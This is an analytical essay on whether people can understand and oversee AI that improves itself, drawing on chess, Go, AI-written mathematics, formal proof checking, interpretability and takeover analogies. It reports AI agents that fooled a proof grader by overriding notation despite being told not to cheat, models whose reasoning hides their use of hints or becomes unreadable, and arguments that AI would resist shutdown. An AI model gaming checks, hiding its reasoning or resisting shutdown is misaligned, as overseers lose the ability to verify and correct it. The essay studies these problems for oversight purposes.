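*From Grind to Grasp* proposes a stricter test than counting how much work AI does. To pass, a system has to help build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. These gains must also continue from one successor to the next.

Suppose a company gives its best model a fixed number of chips and asks it to make AI software twice as efficient without human researchers. The company then uses the improved software to train a successor, which gets the same chips and the same task. If the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 7, the loop is sustaining itself, at least for now. If they take 12, 14 and 17 months, the models are still improving themselves, but progress is slowing. The company would need several rounds to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. It would also have to test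 the successors on a wide range of research, in case they had improved only at the parts that are easy to score.

Companies are unlikely to leave their researchers idle for three years to test this, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest more practical measurements. Companies could publish how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They could also give randomly chosen teams a more capable model than others. If those teams made no more progress than the rest, that part of the loop would be weak, however much code the model wrote. If they made much more, the company could compare the gain with the 15% threshold.

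Companies could run such a trial now, and only they have the models, staff and records it needs. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report measurements of this kind, because a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

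## Can people understand what more capable machines produce?

Even if AI speeds up its own development, people would be in the spider's position only if they could no longer understand what the machines produced. Machines already outperform everyone at a few things. Programs have beaten the best players at chess and Go for years, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. In these fields we can see how much people can still predict, check, follow and find for themselves.

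### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so there was no particular reason for it to arrive at human ideas about chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

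The researchers first recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network as it compared possible continuations of a game. For each position, they looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger in the line AlphaZero chose than in the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as an unnamed candidate concept. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version improved on other positions of the same kind. They tested whether the concept was new by comparing it with the activity that human games produced in the network. They kept only the concepts that passed both tests.

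Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words, because they had only patterns of activity and examples.

Four players is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. The players may also have got used to the style of puzzle. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, so the grandmasters may have learned to match those moves without being able to say why they were right.

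A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. Those concepts are the most relevant to cognitive closure. So the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show that they could learn all of them. It is still evidence against the strict form of the spider comparison, since no amount of study would help a spider understand a book.

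### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. By this measure, human play changed little for decades, then improved soon after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these moves were better than the new moves of earlier years.

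*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves, suggests that the professionals did more than memorise the program's usual openings. Professionals could study AlphaGo's games soon after it played them, but they began to choose moves as an AI would only once they had programs that displayed the continuations they were analysing and the estimated chance of winning after each. Players without access to such programs didn't improve in the same way.

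Go programs don't explain their moves in the ordinary sense. A player sees that one move wins 58% of the time and another 51%, along with the likely replies, and has to work out the reason herself. Professionals seem to be good at this. For example, teachers used to warn pupils against invading a corner at the start of the game, but after the programs did it repeatedly, professionals adopted the move and found reasons for it.

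The best programs still beat the best people, though, so the players can follow some of the programs' ideas but can't produce enough of them on their own.

Working with a machine helps only for a while. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. Today a person can add little to a strong chess engine. The article argues that AI for science is only now approaching the stage where people and machines work best together, and that its discoveries may later become so hard to read that nobody uses them.

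### The Navier–Stokes proof

Go players can at least see every move on a board they know, but a machine doing mathematics can introduce new objects that the reader has to learn about.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't do that, so the equations would no longer describe the fluid if it happened. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

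In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that the company's AI agents had found a case in which a fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force pushes on it. A vortex forms, then spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. The hard part was making the huge terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the outside force stays finite.

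The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that the published result is narrower than the first announcement. The official problem can be settled in several ways, and OpenAI's agents settled it for a fluid pushed by an outside force. Whether a fluid can break down in the same way without that force is a separate question.

About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and produced a proof after 88 hours. They sent one another 2.7 million messages, which nobody is likely to read in full.

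The proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own mathematics, said the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medalist, said the point of the problem had always been the human understanding behind the answer.

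The complaints are mostly about the writing, so the resemblance to Chiang's story about the metahumans is limited. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after a serious rewrite, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. Buckmaster had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they also relied heavily on AI. He admits the paper they rushed out isn't very well written either, though he says its introduction has all the key ideas.

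Two weeks is also a short time. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about 70 pages long, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians needed around three years and several book-length expositions to be sure it was correct, but nobody concluded that his concepts were beyond them. If the Navier–Stokes proof is still this opaque after ten years of serious attempts to understand it, that would be much better evidence of a difference in kind.

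### How to check a proof without understanding it

OpenAI published a proof that mathematicians can't yet read, along with a version in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. According to Gómez-Serrano, the Lean version compiled as expected, and mathematicians seem to agree on that basis that the result is correct.

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean, a proof-checking program, that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first has to define "even", say as twice some whole number. She can then call her two numbers 2j and 2k, write their sum as 2j + 2k, and cite the rule that turns this into 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. Lean confirms that each line follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule. It checks a million-line proof the same way, and the part of the program that does the final checking is small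 enough for experts to inspect.

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement of a theorem, so the reader can skip the proof. But a person still has to check whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero. This convention is convenient and harmless once you know about it, but a theorem that looks like a surprising fact about division might be true only because of it. For Navier–Stokes, someone has to confirm that the Lean definitions of "smooth", "force" and "finite energy" match the official problem. That takes an expert, but it is far less work than following the proof.

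A Google DeepMind experiment, which Anthropic's Jack Clark describes in his newsletter *Import AI 480*, shows how AI agents can fool an automatic grader. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 formal problems, some of them unsolved, and told them not to cheat. In the first hour, the agents correctly solved 37. One agent then found that it could get past the grader by overriding the notation, which changes what the symbols in a problem stand for. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34.

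About a quarter of the agents objected, and some told the organisers exactly what was wrong. A person could also have caught the trick without understanding any of the mathematics by comparing the altered problems with the originals, but nothing in the grader's result suggested a need to.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for any of this to matter much. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, 166 pages would take more than three years, and research papers are denser than textbooks. GPT-6 Astra produced and verified the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Both rival projects relied on Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

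This lets people check a result with almost no understanding of it in the other three senses. Anyone with a computer can now confirm the Navier–Stokes result, including people who couldn't follow the first page of the proof. However, this works only for claims that people can state precisely in terms they already understand. They can't state a claim such as "this policy will make the country better off" in Lean for a computer to check.

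### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, so the difficulty was no longer limited to one badly written paper. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups of related papers. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

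Checking has fallen behind, even with Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments themselves. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Someone found the error quickly, which is encouraging, but a careful reader can find a sign error without understanding the whole argument. A subtler mistake could take much longer to find.

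Nobody can say how many of the remaining manuscripts contain mistakes until people read them or a computer checks them. A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

To make the work easier to follow, OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 groups, and people edited one of the papers to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts as well, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI reportedly withheld them.

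The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In a note in *Import AI 482*, Clark suspects that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding such papers than the machines spent producing them. If each of the 372 groups took a hundred times as long, or 300 hours, the total would be about 112,000 hours, or 56 years of full-time work for one mathematician. A few hundred mathematicians could do it in a few months if they worked on nothing else.

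So people can understand this batch. Whether they could keep up depends on how often new batches arrive. OpenAI's model produced this one during an evaluation, and other companies have similar systems. Clark also reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2008. The system found a proof on the third day, Lean verified it, and the system then improved the result twice. Aaronson had argued that a person could understand any AI that ran slowly enough, and the proof of his own conjecture would be a good test of that claim.

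### Machine hermeneutics

Hermeneutics is the study of how to interpret texts, originally mostly scripture. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Clark (2026) used the term "machine hermeneutics" in *Import AI 473* for the work of interpreting what machines discover. The piece is a short story set in 2032, so it is no more evidence about the future than Chiang's is, but it describes a method that people could use.

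His interpreters start from the last human discoveries. They search the machines' papers for references to human work, then bring together the surviving experts on that work to build a path from what they know to what the machines found. A mathematician does roughly the same when she reads a hard paper in a neighbouring field. In the story, the paths get longer and less reliable as the machines keep building on their own results.

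Suppose machines produce one important idea a week, and people need two weeks to understand each. After a year, people are 26 ideas behind, and after two years they are 52 behind. If the ideas were independent, people could study the most useful ones and ignore the rest. But if each idea depends on the one before, they can't skip ahead, so they never understand the newest idea, even if every idea in the series is one they could understand with enough time.

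In the second story, from *Import AI 482*, the law forbids machines to use any discovery until people can fully explain it. At first, explaining a discovery only takes time. Later the machines invent an idea, use it to design an instrument, and use the instrument to make the next discovery, so the interpreters have to understand each step. In the example above, such a law would let people keep up only by halving the speed at which machines could use their ideas.

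*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) quotes Chiang's story and adopts the view that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, so there is no science beyond our language. On this view, a machine that makes discoveries it can't explain to us has done only half the job, and engineers should try to build machines that both discover and explain. That seems a sensible goal, but defining science this way doesn't show whether it is achievable. An effective drug would still cure people if nobody could explain how it worked, whether or not we counted its discovery as science.

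OpenAI set the Navier–Stokes agents to find a proof, not to explain it, and a proof can pass Lean's checks without helping a reader at all. A system also trained to write for mathematicians might have produced a much clearer paper, so we can't yet tell how much of the difficulty comes from the mathematics itself.

### Reading the network itself

People can try to see how a machine works from the inside without relying on it to explain itself, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Interpretability researchers do the same with language models. As a model processes each word, its network produces long lists of numbers, and the researchers look in them for patterns that stand for something recognisable. They then change a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes as they expect.

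In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern for Texas between the question and the answer, although the model never wrote "Texas". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first.

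Another of their examples shows why asking a model how it reached an answer isn't enough. To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The explanation was clear and its arithmetic was correct, but it didn't describe what the model had done.

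*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a less familiar method, which the same model uses to place line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters it has used by moving along a curve in a space with several dimensions. It calculates how much room is left by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. No engineer designed this method, and a person wouldn't count that way, but the researchers could work it out, test it and describe it to other people.

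These successes are small. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even then, it captured only part of the computation. Anthropic added that people needed a few hours to understand the method's output for prompts of only a few dozen words. By comparison, the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the summaries.

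Researchers are also more likely to find concepts they already know. They recognise the pattern for Texas because they know what Texas is. If a network used a concept that no human has, its pattern might look like noise, or like a muddled version of something familiar. The curve for counting characters is reassuring, but it still only represented a number. The parts of the network that nobody has interpreted may hold more patterns of the same sort or concepts we can't form, and we can't tell which with today's methods.

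### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

The easiest way to follow what a language model is doing has been to read what it writes while it works. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, mostly in ordinary language. This may not last, because companies train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, and a model can get the reward even if nobody can read its reasoning.

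Early signs of machine reasoning that people struggle to follow appeared in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero almost entirely by rewarding correct answers, and found that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. When the company added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became more readable but the model did slightly worse. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that used words such as "overshadow" and "marinade" in ways that made no sense to them.

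Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested fourteen models and found that most, though not the Claude models, sometimes reasoned in text that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, then gave readable answers. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions, where people would most want to read it. When Jose limited a model to the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seemed to help. But when a model tried the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the strange text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training.

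Readable reasoning can also mislead. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to the questions they gave models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument and wrongly thought it showed how the model had reached its answer. This is a mild version of Yampolskiy's worry about explanations that only make people feel they understand.

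OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

A machine's reasoning can be unreadable even when its ideas are no more advanced than ours. Companies could probably keep the reasoning readable by training for it, as DeepSeek did, if they were willing to accept somewhat weaker models. Nobody knows whether the loss in ability would stay small as the models improve. A model that can think only in sentences people can follow might eventually be much less capable than one without that restriction.

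### How close these cases come to the disputed one

The machines in most of these examples learned from us. Language models train on human writing, and the Navier–Stokes agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. Those agents used human definitions to answer a question that people had asked. A superintelligence might ask its own questions, in terms that nobody had defined. Lean would be much less useful for those questions, because we learn little from checking a proof if we don't understand what it proves.

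AlphaZero is the best exception, since it learned nothing from human games and grandmasters could still learn from it. But chess has only 64 squares, and people know every rule. This shows that a machine can develop separately from people and still produce ideas they can learn, at least when both are working in the same small domain.

Today's machines also have serious weaknesses, even at what they do best. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games by letting KataGo surround some of its stones and then surrounding KataGo's stones in turn, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. The trick would not work against a competent human player, but people learned it and beat KataGo without a computer's help, whereas no spider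 is known to have outwitted a person in a comparable way.

In every case here, people also knew they were missing something. The grandmasters saw that they had failed to solve a puzzle, and the mathematicians can point to the pages they don't follow. This is very different from the spider, which doesn't know it is missing anything, though a case that nobody had noticed would not appear in any study.

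A better test would start from a result whose statement people understand and whose proof Lean has accepted. Mathematicians would get several years, money, and the help of the best AI systems to explain it. Someone who had never worked on the problem would then have to say, without asking a machine, how the result would change if one of its assumptions did. Success would show that the gap between people and the machine had been one of degree. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people have also failed for decades to explain high-temperature superconductors, and no greater mind produced those. But if people failed with many such results while machines easily answered the same questions, it would be hard to believe that the only problem was badly written proofs.

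## What a gap in understanding would mean for catastrophic risk

The gap in understanding matters for catastrophic risk because people can't correct what they can't follow or forbid options they can't imagine. A proof that nobody can explain is unlikely to hurt anyone, but people have to decide whether to allow a new drug or a plan for a power grid, even if nobody can explain it.

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains their successor, and the company's staff have time to read 100 of them. If one change makes the successor less honest, the staff have a one in ten chance of reading it, and even then they might not see what is wrong with it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, tries to estimate how much research people would have to supervise if AI did all of it. Companies already use AI to help with the reading. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI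 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, quotes Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, as saying it now takes AI to monitor the work of AI agents. This helps if the monitor is a simpler system that people understand well, but otherwise they have to trust two systems they can't follow.

Rules have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's grader blocked the tricks its designers had foreseen, but the agents found another. A general rule such as "don't cheat" covers tricks that nobody has thought of, but someone still has to recognise them as cheating.

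Recursive self-improvement makes both problems worse, because each system helps to produce the next. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who approves a successor's design has to do so without knowing exactly how the successor will act. Suppose each approval carries a 5% risk of letting through a successor with worse goals, and nobody catches the mistake later. After 20 generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 64%.

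### Humans who work for ants

All of this assumes that the machine might not do what people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what could still go wrong if it did. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. He doesn't explain how the ants did this, because he only wants to know whether the ants would be better off.

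In the first memoir, the humans do exactly what ants would ask for. They build bridges for the colony and spear any anteater that comes near. They enjoy the work and never look beyond it, so they never develop a theory of infectious disease. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know why or whether they should do anything about it, and they keep building bridges for the ants that are left.

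The obvious remedy is to give the humans more freedom. The other six memoirs try different ways of doing that:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction in defending ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies, so that they can enjoy killing them. |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies collapse anyway. |
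| Study the world, but only give advice | They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not make an antifungal drug. |
| Anything that leaves the ants and their hills as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that don't know what a planet is. |
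| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree. |

The ants can't find a good instruction. Limiting the humans to actions that ants understand rules out the drug, while allowing other actions risks the anteater farms, and nobody could explain to the ants afterwards what had gone wrong. Asking the humans to work out what ants would want on reflection avoids both problems, but Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could form an opinion about near-light-speed travel would no longer be much like an ant.

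So obedience isn't enough when the one giving the orders lacks the concepts to say what it needs. The memoirs are less alarming as a guide to catastrophe, though, because the fungus would presumably have killed the ants even without humans. In most of the stories, the ants only miss out on help. The exception is the anteater farms, which Conitzer says the ants would think worse than having no humans around.

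People could also test a machine's advice without understanding it, which the ants can't do. Suppose a machine recommends adding a compound to the water supply to prevent an illness that doctors don't recognise. Health officials might not follow the reasoning, but they could add the compound in ten towns and compare the death rates with those in ten others. People already test drugs this way. Such tests only detect harms that someone thinks to measure. If the ants had counted only the anteaters killed near the colony, they would have judged the farms a great success.

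Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have a weaker machine in mind, perhaps one that people could still follow with a lot of effort and help. He isn't convinced that AI will stop there, and notes that people still don't have a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. But he thinks a more realistic possibility is a machine that is far better than us at engineering and worse at other things. It might release an organism that kills everyone, by accident or because somebody told it to, even if people could understand every thought it had.

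### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky argues that we could predict how a machine's plans would turn out even if we couldn't understand them. His example is Kasparov, whose chess moves he can't guess but whose victory he expects. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the site LessWrong, states the general rule that as a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its exact moves and more sure of the result. The entry uses this rule to reject the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own.

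Someone who worries about AI can therefore say "I don't know how it would defeat us, but it would" without contradicting herself. An optimist can reason the same way, as Yudkowsky's visitor does when he trusts his friend to get him to the airport, though he doesn't know the route himself.

Read the Sequences states that both forecasts depend on knowing the goal. A reader's comment on the same essay contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. We can work out that the ball will end up at the bottom if we know how likely it is to bounce each way, but with Kasparov we also need to know that he is trying to win.

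Suppose the owner of a very strong chess program has set it either to win or to lose, and a spectator doesn't know which. The program's skill makes one of those results almost certain, but if the spectator thinks the two settings are equally likely, her forecast is no better than a coin toss. A stronger program wouldn't improve it.

The usual answer is that some steps are useful for almost any goal. A driver with a nearly empty tank will stop for petrol wherever he is going. Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* describes an interview in which Hinton argues that an AI will work out that it can't achieve its goals if it ceases to exist, and will then try to keep existing even though nobody told it to.

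This makes some behaviour predictable, but not necessarily disastrous. A driver who needs petrol will probably pay for it rather than steal it, because he cares about other things and somebody might call the police. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to believe that the machine gave little weight to people and that nobody could stop it. Intelligence alone doesn't establish either, so we would need evidence about how companies train their systems and how those systems behave.

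### Gorillas, bears and building sites

Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar "second species" argument in the essay that opens his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Its single premise is that machines with general intelligence would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He concludes that this is scary, and adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

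Carlsmith says the argument is "very far from airtight logic". Comparisons of this kind tend to run together three claims:

- The machine is more capable than we are.
- It has power over us.
- It is indifferent or hostile to us.

Carlsmith's examples show that greater intelligence, power over another creature, and harm to it don't always occur together. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003, one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The bear had power over them without being more intelligent. The filmmaker Craig Foster, who swam every day with a wild octopus off South Africa, was more intelligent than the octopus and could easily have hurt her, but he didn't, and she came to ride on his hand.

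Hinton compares us to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. This comparison, his best known, isn't about intelligence either, since a grown tiger is stronger than its owner but not cleverer. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton, in the same interview, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess".

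The comparison with gorillas supports the claim about power well, but it is less useful for the claim about attitude, because people have hunted gorillas and destroyed their forests but have also set up national parks to protect them. Bostrom's point is that the gorillas had no say in any of this, but that doesn't determine how well they do.

Yudkowsky's comparison with ants is meant to add what the spider comparison leaves out, a superintelligence's attitude toward people. He says that people who put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are trying to build a skyscraper, not to kill the ants. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies his book with Nate Soares, rejects the idea that machines would take revenge on us for making them work without pay, since a machine could be highly intelligent without anything like human resentment.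 It also rejects the idea that a superintelligence would misunderstand its orders, arguing that the machine would know exactly what people meant and not care.

Indifference is the most plausible of the three attitudes for a mind with no human history, but it still needs an argument. Builders in Britain often have to move protected newts before they start work, because enough people care about newts to have passed a law. The difference in how builders treat newts and ants has nothing to do with the builders' intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for indifference rests on training, which they think will produce strange behaviour that nobody asked for. Carlsmith notes that people get to build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over what humans would want.

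### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

Some critics think it is premature to discuss what superintelligent machines would do to us. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport complains that Yudkowsky described this in an interview without explaining how anyone would make such machines. He compares this to a speaker at a bioethics conference spending an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why he thought anyone was about to clone one. Newport regards recursive self-improvement as a way of avoiding the question of how superintelligence would be made.

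A reader who works on AI safety replied that the comparison leaves out what is happening in the laboratory. He argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take fifteen years rather than five, people certainly should give talks about fences. He also compared superintelligence to a heater beside a curtain, which people would move without waiting for proof that it will start a fire.

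The reader's argument is stronger, provided that the chance isn't tiny. Newport also argued that current models were weak, and said they struggled to write anything much more advanced than simple demonstration programs. He said this in the weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025, and it is no longer true of current models. He also asked how the improvement would happen, which is still a fair question, and the models of growth and the measurements from AI companies are attempts to answer it.

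In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao objects to the concepts rather than the forecast. He says that people take something they see in themselves, such as intelligence or intention, and imagine a "super" version of it. They end up with a machine that has superintelligence, "superintentions" ranging from indifferent to hostile, and the "supercapability" to carry them out. They support this idea by extending a trend in something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a program can calculate in Go. But Go is a closed game, and a printed bus timetable arguably extends a thousand moves ahead without being intelligent.

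Rao is right that each "super" needs its own argument. But he also said that these words mean nothing unless there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to be a salamander. He doubted this of the language model GPT-3 because it had learned from internet text instead of from living in the world. He thought a robot might qualify, but that getting from there to a machine worth fearing in a special way was about as likely as discovering ghosts.

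Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, is a problem for this part of his case. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that we can be sure it had no passion for chess, because programmers wrote and understood all of its code. If a program can competently pursue a win without any inner experience, a more general program might pursue other goals in the same way, and people in its way would have the same reasons to worry as if it had inner experience.

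### Care instead of control

In the interview that Mind Revolution describes, Hinton asks how many examples there are of something controlling a thing much smarter than itself. The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answers that there are none.

People can control others whose work they don't understand. The directors of a drug company can't follow most of the chemistry, but they can dismiss the chemists. Hinton could reply that his claim was about things that are much more intelligent, and that chemists are only slightly smarter than directors, if at all. But that restriction leaves hardly any cases to look at. Humans are the only species that is vastly more intelligent than the others around it, and no other species designed us or chose what we learned. The absence of examples is a reason for caution, but it comes from a single case in which no other species tried to control us.

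Hinton himself has elsewhere suggested an exception, a baby and its mother. The baby can't overpower or outwit her, yet its crying largely determines what she does, because she cares about it. He proposes building something like maternal care into AI. In the interview, he says we would like these systems to care about us more than about themselves, and that almost no resources are going into working out how to make that happen.

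This would solve some of the ants' problems, because a mother can do things her baby doesn't understand, such as having it vaccinated while it screams. But the baby doesn't control its mother, and people who relied on maternal care from a machine would have to give up much of the control that Conitzer thinks researchers want. They would also have to accept the machine's view of what is good for them. Conitzer thinks we might feel more comfortable about this if there are objective facts about right and wrong, since a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover them. He adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out.

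Mind Revolution argues that the plan would fail for another reason. On Hinton's account, an AI reasons its way to self-preservation, whereas people would have to train it to care. Mind Revolution says self-preservation will override caring when the two conflict.

Hinton describes staying in existence as a sub-goal, which a machine adopts because it serves some other goal. If that other goal is to protect people, the machine has no reason to save itself at their expense, just as a parent who stays healthy for her children's sake may still run into a burning house to fetch them. The harder problem is finding out whether training has given the machine that goal. A machine that cared about us and one that only pretended to might behave identically for years, and to tell them apart we would need an understanding of them that we may not have.

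Yoshua Bengio's alternative is an AI that makes predictions and gives advice but never acts. Hinton says this possibility has made him more optimistic. Such an AI resembles the humans in the memoir where they are only allowed to advise the ants, so its value would depend on how much of its advice we could use. We would do better than the ants because we could at least ask for a simpler version.

### Slowing down and reading more

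Those who worry most about the gap want to slow AI's self-improvement while people can still follow it. Chan and colleagues warn that people may have "little to no oversight" of AI research once machines do it, which would make it more likely that superintelligent systems escape human control for good. They suggest that governments place auditors inside AI companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, require companies to do AI research on isolated networks, and have a way to shut down dangerous experiments. Countries would also need to develop, in advance, ways to verify one another's promises. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, so their companies haven't necessarily agreed to these proposals.

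One of Newport's readers says that Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban on building stronger language models, and thinks a ban on superintelligence itself would be easier to win support for, because people wouldn't be giving up anything they were close to having. It would also be harder to enforce, since nobody knows how close a given model is to superintelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who were split on whether regulators should set red lines at all. Almost all of them favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use, in which case the public wouldn't see the models that mattered most.

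People who are more hopeful that humans can understand a superintelligence would rather work on explanation and checking. They could fund interpretability research, require formal proofs where a claim allows one, and train systems to write for human readers as well as to get the right answer. Conitzer thinks advanced but not yet superhuman AI might help, though he warns that it would have about as little insight as we do into how things look to a superintelligence.

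The better policy depends partly on the kind of gap. If the gap is one of degree, slowing down and investing in explanation support each other, because slowing down gives people more time to read and better tools let them read more in that time. If it is one of kind, a speed limit only postpones the point at which people stop understanding. They would have to stop development before that point or find a way to be confident of the machine's goals without following its reasoning.

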